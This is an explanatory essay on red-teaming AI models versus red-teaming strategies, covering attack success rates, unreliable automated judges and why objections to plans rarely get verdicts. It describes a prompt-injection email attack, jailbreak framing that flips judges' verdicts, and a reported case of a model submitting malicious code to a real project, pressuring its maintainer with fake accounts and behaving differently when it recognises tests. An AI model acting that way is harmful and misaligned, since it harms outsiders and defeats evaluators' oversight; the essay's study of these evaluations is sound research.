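# Red-teaming strategies and red-teaming models: the difference that ground truth and feedback make

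## Two practices that share the name red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking something on its owner's behalf, or arguing against it, to find out how it could fail. In artificial intelligence, the word covers both red-teaming models, which means trying to make them misbehave, and red-teaming strategies, which means looking for ways a plan for handling AI could go wrong. Both activities produce lists of failures that can look much alike, but they differ in how people learn whether an item on the list is correct.

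A tester red-teaming a model might target an AI assistant that can access a company's private data and read and send email. The tester emails the company a message with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to forward the accounts to an outside address. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes an attack of this sort from a real red-teaming exercise. The tester then checks whether the accounts arrived in the outside inbox, which takes a few seconds.

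The second finding is an objection to a proposed treaty. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. When the group announced it online, one reader proposed a stricter arrangement, with tight limits on publishing AI research and with Chinese officials and researchers permanently inside American laboratories and Americans inside Chinese ones. Another reader objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm once somebody found it, and each could secretly break the deal and run the algorithm without the other noticing. The objection may well be right, but nobody can check it because neither the treaty nor the algorithm exists.

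*Model red-teaming* means attacking an AI model or product to make it do something its makers don't want it to do. *Strategy red-teaming* means systematically searching for ways a plan or policy could fail, before anyone carries it out.

The email attack can be checked against *ground truth*, a fact that doesn't depend on what the critic thinks and that someone else can use to judge whether the finding is right. (Remote-sensing scientists were using the term by the early 1970s for measurements taken on the ground to calibrate readings from above.) The objection to the treaty has no ground truth yet. It has supporters and opponents, some of them well informed, and their agreement is evidence of a sort, but it is still opinion.

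Ground truth makes a *feedback loop* possible, in which somebody checks a finding, the person who made it learns the result, and the next attempt improves. A tester whose first hidden instruction fails can reword it and send it again, and after an afternoon will know a good deal about which wordings work. The treaty's critic gets replies rather than test results. If the replies are mistaken, the critic's judgement may get worse without anything in the exchange revealing it.

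Organisations also need a feedback loop. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes it as a series of tasks: track the problems the red team found, rank them by risk, fix them, and verify that the fixes have not caused new problems. The paper calls red-teaming without this loop "merely a performative exercise". For comparing the two practices, the loop that matters most is one that corrects the critic rather than the product.

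### How the word moved from war plans to chatbots

The red-teaming of plans is the older practice. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, follow earlier historians in tracing the key ideas further back, to warfare and religious practice. The name is more recent. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for the side that modelled Soviet behaviour, against a blue team that stood for the United States.

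The term then broadened in American defence circles. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, applied it to any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. This covered devil's advocates and boards of independent advisers as well as teams that play the enemy. One of the report's examples of a devil's advocate is the 1998 commission on ballistic missiles under Donald Rumsfeld. Its members examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about the threat, without attacking or breaking into any system.

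Governments still use the broad sense. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes a red team as subjecting an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions" to rigorous analysis and challenge. A notice of April 2026 recommends the handbook to both civilian and military readers. The handbook also warns against confusing a red team with a red cell, a group that takes on the viewpoint of an adversary or some other important party. By these definitions, much of what AI companies call a red team is closer to a red cell.

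The narrower sense came through computer security. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems by simulating attackers and identifying weaknesses to repair. In the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" of specialists for similar work. Security professionals kept some of the older breadth, at least in how they defined the term. Feffer and colleagues report a distinction between penetration testing, in which experts try to find holes in a system, and red-teaming, in which they model an adversary and map the whole range of weaknesses from that adversary's point of view. But red teams now tested computer networks, which exist before the team arrives and which an intruder either gains access to or fails to.

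AI developers took the word from security, and its meaning narrowed again. After a workshop with people from universities, government and industry, CSET (2025) reported that to many people an AI red team is a group of testers who try to "break" a model by getting it to produce unwanted outputs. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few AI specialists without a military or security background had heard of red-teaming. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. A US executive order of 2023 mentioned the practice eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

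Feffer and colleagues thought that definition was too vague to use in regulation. It doesn't specify which risks testers should look for, who should take part or what anyone must do with the results. They compared six exercises, most of them at AI companies, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. Some companies ran a single round of attacks, while others used early rounds to choose targets for later ones. Some looked for risks to national security, and others for "harmful" behaviour in general.

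Majumdar and colleagues object instead that the industry red-teams at the wrong scale. They separate micro-level red-teaming, which probes the model, from macro-level red-teaming, which follows the whole system through seven stages from first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what new problems the project might create in related areas. They argue that red-teaming was meant to challenge assumptions early, and that testing something a company has already built does not do this.

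They have a point about coverage, since a chatbot can pass every attack and still be the wrong product. But they give little credit to a benefit of the narrowing, which is that testers can find out today whether a prompt gets past the safeguards. Whether an organisation should be using AI for a task is usually the more important question, but a team can ask it for years without learning whether it is any good at answering it.

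### What there is to attack in a strategy

A model red-teamer knows what the target is, but a strategy red-teamer has to break the target down, because a strategy for the transition to very capable AI has several parts that fail in different ways.

A strategy has a goal, such as delaying superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. It rests on assumptions about the world, for instance that building superintelligence takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can find and count. It lays out steps: governments declare their data centres, let inspectors in, and then cap the computing power that a company may use. It names the actors who must take those steps, perhaps a regulator in each country that is independent enough to shut down a powerful company. It should also have a fallback in case the agreement between governments breaks down, such as placing new data centres where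 a rival power could disable them.

An objection can target any of these. Somebody may dispute the goal by arguing that delay isn't worthwhile, which is largely a disagreement about values that no event would settle. An objection to an assumption is more like a scientific claim. For example, a clever enough algorithm might run on modest hardware, and then counting data centres would miss it. A critic can also object that some political systems don't have independent regulators and are unlikely to create them for a treaty, and history offers a fair amount of evidence on that. The claim that a government would cheat is also about an actor, but it is a forecast of what particular leaders would do under pressures that no leader has yet faced.

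Objections also interact in a way that most attacks on a model do not. If the fallback is good, showing that the agreement would probably collapse identifies a drawback of the plan but may not defeat the case for it. A successful email attack, however, reveals a flaw in the assistant regardless of its other properties.

### The two practices compared

In their typical forms the practices differ as follows.

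| | Model red-teaming | Strategy red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | An AI model or product that already exists | A plan or policy that nobody has carried out yet |
| Evidence of failure | A forbidden output or action, preserved in a log | An argument, often with historical parallels |
| Time to verdict | Seconds to days | Years or decades, and often no verdict at all |
| Number of trials | Up to many thousands on the same model | One at most |
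| Who decides | A person or program applying the exercise's definition of harm | Events, if they ever bear on the question; until then, the plan's owners and readers |

Red-teaming a model can produce many trials. One of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, on an early model from the AI company Anthropic, led to the release of 38,961 recorded attacks. With that many attempts, a developer can calculate an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counted as successful, and compare this month's model with last month's. A treaty between two particular governments happens only once, and even if it collapses, observers will go on arguing about whether it collapsed for the reason the critic gave.

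CSET compares testing a model to hiring a team to break into a bank vault. If the team gets in, the vault has a weakness. But the bank must first choose which kinds of burglar to test against, because a test with lockpicks and rope shows little about whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door. Security professionals call this choice a threat model. In AI, it also determines what counts as harm, so even the quickest verdict depends on a human decision. A machine often applies that decision. More than half of the evaluation tools in the same survey used an AI model to score the outputs.

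So the contrast is one of degree, and there are awkward cases on both sides.

Some red-teaming exercises test models. A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but as CSET points out, failed attacks don't prove that it has none; the testers may have run out of time or ideas. It is also often unclear what would count as breaking a model. For example, how much more dangerous a model makes a hacker depends partly on the hacker's skill and use of the model, which a red team can imitate, but also on the network under attack, which a test of the model alone leaves out. A finding that a model gives attackers dangerous help is therefore partly a forecast about the world outside the laboratory, and it has some of the same problems as the treaty objection.

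Some parts of a plan can be tested. The Defense Science Board distinguished red teams that examine a single product or project from those that examine the direction of a whole enterprise. If a shipyard plans to raise its output from five ships a year to six, everyone knows by the end of the year whether the plan worked. A plan to merge two defence electronics companies takes longer to judge, and for decisions of that size the board's entry under success and cost of failure begins "Unknown for years". The board sorted assumptions similarly. A firm that believes its product is better than a rival's can check by taking the rival's product apart and talking to customers. The belief that the rival has a better process for introducing new products is much harder to prove, though in pharmaceuticals, cars and mobile phones it turned out to be the one that mattered.

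A critic can sometimes test an argument about a plan by building something. In the early 1990s, there was concern that an unsophisticated enemy might defeat American missile defence interceptors with simple tricks. The missile defence programme's managers set up small teams of about six people, mostly young officers and civilian officials with recent engineering degrees, and gave them no classified information. The teams designed countermeasures with commercial software and standard machine tools, often built them, and in several cases demonstrated them in flight tests. This work provided ground truth about part of a strategy. Such evidence helps a plan only if the plan's owners act on it, and the Defense Science Board could not tell whether the work had much effect on the programme.

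A plan that is about to be carried out can also be tested quickly. In May 1942 Japanese officers spent four days war-gaming their coming operation at Midway. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank. The reply was vague, and nobody prepared for the possibility. The presiding admiral also set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. Enemy carriers did appear in early June, about a month after the question was raised. That confirmed it had been a good question, but with losses no one would accept in exchange for feedback.

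A red team could test some parts of an AI treaty but not others. Engineers could build the device that is supposed to monitor a data centre and have a red team try to fool it, which would give a clear result about whether a government could cheat. The test would not address the part of the objection about whether a government would choose to cheat ten years into the agreement, with a rival it distrusts.

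## How an attack on a model is scored, and where the score goes wrong

Model red-teaming runs in a loop. For the assistant that can read and send a company's email, the testers first write down the behaviour they forbid, such as sending account data outside the company. They then attack the assistant, and a *judge*, either a person or a program, marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The developers change something in response, perhaps by training the assistant on the attacks that worked or by filtering its outgoing mail. The testers then rerun the old attacks and add new ones, to check that the fix stops more than the exact wording they used the first time.

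In this example the judge has an easy job, because the accounts either turn up in the outside inbox or they don't. Most published red-teaming deals with text, which is harder to mark. Testers send a chatbot requests that it ought to refuse, packaged so as to get past its training (a *jailbreak*), and then somebody has to decide which of the answers are harmful. With thousands of answers, the somebody is usually a program. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. In 39 of them the researchers used a classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In 35 they gave a general chat model instructions for grading, and in 14 they searched for stock phrases of refusal and counted any answer without one as a success. Only 13 used human readers. (Many papers combined methods.)

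Papers often skip the first step of the loop, which is to define harm. Of the 76 papers, 23 contain no definition and only five develop their own. Many of the rest borrow one from earlier work or count whatever the judging program flags as harmful. A reported success rate of 40% then means that a particular program flagged 40% of the answers, and the reader has to find out what that program flags.

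### What a success rate is supposed to estimate

People mostly use the attack success rate to compare one version of a model with the next, or a new attack with older ones. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) sets out when such comparisons make sense, using tools from the social sciences, where researchers often have to measure things they can't observe directly.

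Their framework separates what testers want to know from what they measure. Testers would like to mark answers by an *ideal success criterion*, a rule that always gives the correct verdict. They have no such rule, so they use a judge that makes mistakes. They also want results that reflect a *distribution of goals*, meaning the range of things attackers might want from the model and how common each one is. Their test prompts are a sample from that distribution, possibly a poor one. The ideal criterion, the distribution of goals and the conditions of the attack, such as how many tries the attacker gets, together determine the true probability that an attack succeeds. The measured success rate is an estimate of that probability.

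On this account, two rates are comparable only if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the true probabilities the rates estimate be worth comparing. *Measurement validity* requires that each rate estimate its probability accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the coherence condition, however many patients it enrolled.

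Red-teaming researchers have compared jailbreaking methods without giving them the same number of tries. One study reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an established one against the same model. The researchers took one answer per prompt for the established method but 392 for the new one, and counted a success if the most promising of the 392 was harmful. The extra tries alone can produce a gap that large. If a prompt works one time in a hundred, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

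Chouldechova and colleagues then tried 160 prompts without a jailbreak, 50 times each, on a model that had been among the safest in an earlier comparison. Their judge marked at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that comparison had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries, though with a slightly different judge. Both ways of counting are legitimate, since some attackers are willing to try 392 times, but the results can't be compared side by side in one table.

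Validity can fail because of the prompts. Those same 160 "harmful" prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a provider's policy does not forbid under any reasonable reading. Giving the tips still makes a model look slightly less safe.

It can also fail because of the judge, and here some algebra helps. Let *α* be the true share of attacks that succeed, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. On average the reported rate will be

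*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

In an example from the paper, attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge marks 80% of the answers from each system correctly. The reported success rates are still 46% and 60%. Those figures fit a judge with *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the first system, and *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 on the second. The first system looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on the two systems.

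### Judges against human readers

That example is invented, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested real judges against human labels. People labelled the answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack, using 100 requests from a standard collection called HarmBench. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far the model complied, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then ran four automated judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful. On average the judges did hardly better than chance, and one classifier got only 45% right on one combination of model and attack. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong, so agreement among them is not strong evidence that a score is correct.

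The paper gives the number of labelled answers as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, but the two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642. It also swaps two percentages, reporting the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The swap matters because a separate automated judge had already flagged all these answers as harmful, and human readers agreed with it only about 22% of the time.

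That screening also makes the coin-flip result look worse than it is. To avoid spending their labelling budget on plain refusals, the researchers had people label only answers that the screening judge had flagged. That judge had therefore already misclassified every harmless answer in the pool, so it isn't surprising that other judges misclassified many of them too. On a less selective pool, judges can do much better. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested one of the same four judges, the HarmBench classifier, on 596 answers that three people each had labelled, and it matched the majority 90% of the time. The conditions were favourable, since HarmBench's makers had assembled the set to validate that classifier. Still, a success rate is based on the answers that look like successes, so good accuracy on refusals can't make up for poor accuracy on those answers.

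### Correcting the rate, and what the correction ignores

Both papers recommend correcting the reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's *precision*, the share of its "success" verdicts that are right.

Suppose a team makes 200 attacks and the judge marks 80 as successful, a success rate of 40%. People then read a sample of the 80 and find that half of the verdicts were right, so the judge's precision is 0.5. About 40 of the 80 attacks really succeeded, and the corrected success rate is 40% × 0.5 = 20%.

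The correction can change how attacks rank. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack that had looked strongest turned out to be the weakest. It makes up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave it many chances to produce a harmless answer that the judge would wrongly score as harmful.

But the correction ignores the other 120 attacks, the ones that the judge marked as failures. If 40 of those had in fact worked, then 80 of the 200 attacks succeeded, and the original figure of 40% was right all along, by luck. The missing quantity is *recall*, the share of real successes that the judge catches (*t* in the formula above). The full relation is

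true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall,

and leaving out the last term does no harm only if the judge misses very little.

Some judges miss nearly all harmful answers. Besides the classifier, Gao tested three small chat models as judges on the same 596 answers. Human readers had found about 270 of them (45%) harmful. We can use each judge's precision and recall to calculate the success rate it would have reported.

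| Judge | Precision | Recall | Rate it would report | After precision correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The correction works for the classifier, but for the chat models it slightly lowers a figure that was already too low. Gao didn't tune the grading instructions, so better ones might have helped.

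Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found the same undercounting with a wider range of judges. Eight chat models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5, graded the same sets of 900 answers. On one set, the attack success rates they reported ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another set, one judge counted no successes and another counted 179. The judge that counted none still agreed with a reference judge on 78% of the answers, because most were plain refusals, which both graded correctly.

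The missing successes had mostly been labelled "evasive", a label the smaller judges tended to give when a model delivered the harmful content inside a story. Bin Safi had no settled ground truth for the full sets, but a small human-labelled sample gave an estimate of about 28% for the true success rate on the second set, higher than the figure from any of the eight judges.

A classifier's precision also changes from one test to another, because it depends on what share of the answers are harmful. Gao's classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers, and its precision was 0.835 on a set where 45% of the answers were harmful. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 0.11 on a more robust model that gave harmful answers only 2% of the time. A team that applied the published 0.835 to that model would overstate its rate of harmful answers several times over.

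A better correction is to solve the earlier formula for *α*: *α* = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*). For the two systems in the example, this gives the correct rate of 50%. But it requires separate values of *t* and *f* for each model and each type of attack, so people have to read many of the answers that the judge passed as harmless as well as those it flagged, which almost nobody wants to do.

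Judges sometimes disagree because it isn't settled what counts as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on 1,040 answers from two models. One model, asked for fake news, had written an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. To score such an answer, the researchers running the test have to decide whether an attack succeeds when the model complies with the request or when it produces something that could do harm. Other disagreements were errors. One classifier looked only at the answer and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

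A single human reader labeled attacks as successful on 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The eight judges gave rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. Two of them ranked the models in opposite order, so a researcher who used only one of those two could have published either model as the weaker one, depending on which judge they chose.

### Proving a weakness and proving safety

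The doubts about rates don't apply to what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", a confirmed success that shows a model has a weakness. CSET warned that failed attacks don't show that a model has no weaknesses. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, the chance of 299 straight failures is just under 5%, so a tester who sees them can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million attempts.

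In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean result, meaning a test in which no attack succeeds, helps to tell whether a model's harm rate is some worrying figure or half that figure. On a test of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used set, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is only 1.3. For harms a hundred times rarer still, a clean result hardly changes the odds.

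Kaur concludes that the usual asymmetry can reverse. For harm rates above about 1.3 in a thousand, finding no successful attacks in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than finding one. The calculation is right, but the conclusion applies only to how often a model does harm. If the true rate were one in a hundred, a tester would expect about five successful attacks in 520, so seeing just one also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than seeing none. For rare and catastrophic harms, a developer usually most needs to know whether the model can produce a given harmful output at all. Kaur agrees that, on this question, a single reproducible success outweighs any number of failed attacks.

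Besides sending more prompts, an examiner can make a clean result more informative by using a red team that breaks dangerous models much more often than safe ones. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a team that would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If that team tries once and fails, its failure is as much evidence of safety as a clean run of roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. If the team would break safe and dangerous models equally often, its failure is no evidence of safety, however high its success rate. To measure these percentages for a real team, an examiner needs models whose flaws are already known, such as models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide a goal.

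Even then, the calculation holds only if the test attempts resemble what real attackers will do. Attackers choose their methods after seeing the defences, so their attempts may follow a different distribution from the one tested.

### Models that recognise a test

A verdict is also less reliable if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was running hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported the institute's follow-up that October. The institute tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges in which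 a model could make the same sort of attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the runs, compared with between 0 and 1% for Anthropic's newer models.

The newer models did better on the retest, but their written reasoning often raised the possibility that the challenge was a test of *alignment*, meaning whether a model acts as its makers intend and keeps within its limits. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of runs. The institute concluded that it couldn't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. The newer models may instead be better at recognizing tests.

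Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, notes. The model may misbehave because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra delivered the malicious code in 32% of runs, and in 89% its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such misbehaviour as important evidence anyway. Some models state that they are in a simulation even when real people are using them, and Mythos 5 wrongly described its real targets as part of the exercise.

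It is unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots. One model acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a test, and in 39% of its other runs. Yet recognition had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one run, a model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, then went ahead anyway. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports more refusals when models express awareness of a test.

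These are correlations, and a blatantly dangerous request may look more like a test and also draw more refusals, without one causing the other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

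The institute's investigation also showed that a model can give a red team good answers to its questions and still attack during a task. The researchers edited Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough evidence, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when left to continue its task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 such edits.

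### Checking a verdict by hand

Model red-teamers can resolve most of these problems by reading the logged prompts and answers. They can usually settle a doubtful verdict within a day.

Gao's study shows how this works. As a further test of the judges, Gao added harmless-sounding framing to harmful answers without changing the harmful text itself. At least one kind of framing reversed the verdicts of the three chat models in between 57% and 100% of cases. One might object that the framing had somehow made the answers harmless, so two people independently read 80 of the answers whose verdicts had flipped. They agreed on 75. After a second look at the other five, all 80 turned out to be still harmful. (In two of the five, the framing had fooled one of the human readers as well.)

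Some checks take even less work. Bin Safi suggests printing how many answers a judge put in each category, since a judge with a count of 180 evasive answers and no successes clearly needs checking. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) combines an expert audit of a sample of findings with repeated runs of each attack to see whether the weakness recurs.

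Testers can't tell from the log whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test, but they can change the scenario and run it again. They also can't use the log to decide what should count as harm. For that, they have to return to the first step of the loop and write a better definition, and then they can score the same answers again. Reading the log is often less work than its size suggests. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the eight judges disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those 112 contained 39 of the 48 attacks that had actually worked. At two minutes each, one person can read all 112 in under four hours.

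## Why an objection to a plan seldom gets a verdict

A tester who doubts a score can reread the logged answer or run the attack again, but someone who objects to a plan has to wait for events to show whether the objection was right, and most objections never reach that point.

Sometimes a verdict takes many years. The *AI 2040* scenario runs to 2040, so a reader who thinks the deal between the two governments would break down near the end would have to wait about fourteen years to find out. By then the reader may have forgotten the argument, and will have made many other objections without knowing whether this one was right.

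Many plans are never carried out. In 2009, President Obama was deciding whether to send 30,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan. Vice President Joe Biden argued for a smaller counterterrorism mission, which he said would be easier to sustain politically. Obama sent the soldiers, so nobody found out whether Biden's plan would have gone wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the episode as a case study in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, a paper on how to judge foreign policy decisions.

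Even when a government adopts a plan, the situation an objection concerns may never arise. For example, the fallback mentioned earlier for an AI treaty is to place new data centres where a rival power could disable them. A critic might object that disabling one would start a war. If the treaty holds, nobody disables a data centre, and the objection remains unresolved.

A persuasive objection can also prevent its own test. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, Obama considered bombing it instead, which would have put fewer American lives at risk. But bombing could have killed bystanders, and it would have left nobody there to identify the body. Obama chose the raid. The worry about identification was probably sound, but it will never be tested, because it helped to rule out the bombing. People object to plans largely to get them changed, so it is hard to measure how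 often their objections are right.

Other plans change while people are carrying them out, and so do the measures used to judge them. The United States spent nearly $90 billion over two decades building up the Afghan army, air force and police. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), found that the Pentagon's way of measuring the forces changed five times during the surge of American troops. That made it impossible to track their progress over the long term, so a critic who expected the effort to fail could not have followed it through the military's own ratings.

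A model tester can run the same attack with a safeguard on and then off, but historians can't rerun the Cold War without containment, the American policy of holding Soviet power within its existing limits. In *Evaluating Strategies*, an article for military planners, Miller (2020) points out that analysts often call containment a good strategy because it helped defeat the Soviet Union. But a different strategy might have ended the Cold War sooner or with fewer deaths. The Soviet collapse therefore doesn't settle whether someone who complained in 1950 that containment would cost too much was right.

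### Good decisions with bad results

Even if a government adopts the plan, the condition arises and everybody agrees on what happened, the result can still mislead, because luck played a part in it.

Friedman and Zeckhauser compare two lotteries. One has a 60% chance of paying $10, and the other has a 20% chance of paying $100. The average payouts are $6 and $20, so most people should prefer the second, although it pays nothing four times in five. A critic who warns that the second ticket will probably lose is right and can usually cite the result as evidence, but the second ticket is still the better choice.

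Bad strategies can also succeed. Miller lists luck, overwhelming strength and an opponent with an even worse strategy as possible reasons. It is often hard to tell when this has happened. In 1973 most of Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's military advisers thought that attacking Israel could not force it to make concessions. The war minister refused to draw up the plans, and Sadat dismissed him. Sadat attacked anyway, and Friedman and Zeckhauser take the result as a sign that he foresaw the consequences better than the advisers did. But they also cite an account in which Sadat put the chance of success "as high as thirty percent". If that figure is right, an adviser who said the war would probably fail agreed with Sadat, and the success doesn't show that the adviser misjudged the odds.

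People still tend to judge decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a heart bypass on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the same decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

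That sample was small, and each student rated both versions, with other cases in between. Many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision got a rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a wider gap than in the original. Most participants thought the outcome ought to count in judging a decision, but even those who said it shouldn't gave higher ratings after a success.

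The outcome of a decision should sometimes count in judging it. In Baron and Hershey's experiment, the raters knew the operation carried an 8% risk of death, so they learned nothing new from the death about whether operating had been a sensible bet. Nobody knows the equivalent risk for a treaty. Baron and Hershey accept that people can learn about unknown probabilities from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions, but a treaty between two particular governments provides only one outcome.

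A single outcome still provides some information. Suppose a plan's owner gives it an 80% chance of success and a critic gives it 20%. The owner then puts the chance of failure at 20% and the critic puts it at 80%, so if the plan fails, an onlooker who had thought the two estimates equally credible should now favour the critic's by four to one. If the estimates had been 60% and 40%, the odds would be only 1.5 to one.

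The same calculation can be done with real estimates from the bin Laden raid. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 95%. A CIA red team, set up to take a sceptical view of the evidence, said about 40%. He was there, which favours the 95% estimate over the 40% one by a factor of about 2.4. Friedman and Zeckhauser think an analyst could reasonably leave out the red team's estimate, because it may not have been a genuine opinion. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to judge the president, but an estimate that may not be genuine is a problem for anyone judging red teams. If a team's job is to doubt, its estimates will look bad whenever the thing it doubts is true, and that is little evidence of how well it reasons.

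### Five in a hundred

A rough formula puts most of these obstacles together:

chance of a verdict = *P*(adopted) × *P*(condition arises) × *P*(result can be attributed)

Here *P* is probability. "Adopted" means that somebody carries out the plan in the form the critic attacked, so this factor is lower when owners often drop or repair their plans first. The second factor is the chance that the condition named in the objection arises, given that the plan goes ahead. The third is the chance that observers can then tell from the result whether the critic was right, despite luck, later changes to the plan and the lack of a comparison case.

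With values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.05, so events settle only five objections in a hundred. These values are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured them, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even with much more generous values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, about two-thirds of objections never get a verdict. The formula also leaves out delay, so some of the verdicts it counts will come too late to teach the critic anything.

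The first factor does not apply when an objection disputes a claim that will prove true or false whatever happens to the plan, such as "Superintelligence will need enormous data centres". With the other two factors still at 0.5, the chance of a verdict rises from 5% to 25%. This is one reason to use signposts, which are measurements named in advance that show early whether an assumption is failing.

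The five settled objections aren't typical of the hundred, because the things that stop an objection from getting a verdict are related to how good it is. Suppose that a critic makes 100 objections, each to a different plan, and that half of them are sound. The owners drop or repair 45 of the 50 plans with sound objections. They also drop or repair 35 of the other 50, some because the critic wrongly persuaded them and some for unrelated reasons. That leaves 20 plans, as in the formula, and only five of those have the flaw that the critic named. If the remaining two factors affect sound and unsound objections equally, a critic who was right half the time will appear to have been right a quarter of the time, and the record would look even worse if the owners were better at recognising sound objections.

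Other effects push the opposite way. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Investigators may find the person who warned against a failed plan, but few people look for a memo that predicted disaster for a plan that succeeded, so the mistake doesn't count against its writer. Quick and visible failures are also easier to attribute than slow ones, so a critic who specialises in missed deadlines will build up a record much sooner than one who worries about the gradual decay of institutions. Nobody knows how large any of these effects is for real critics, so there is no obvious way to correct for them.

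### Two doubts at Central Command

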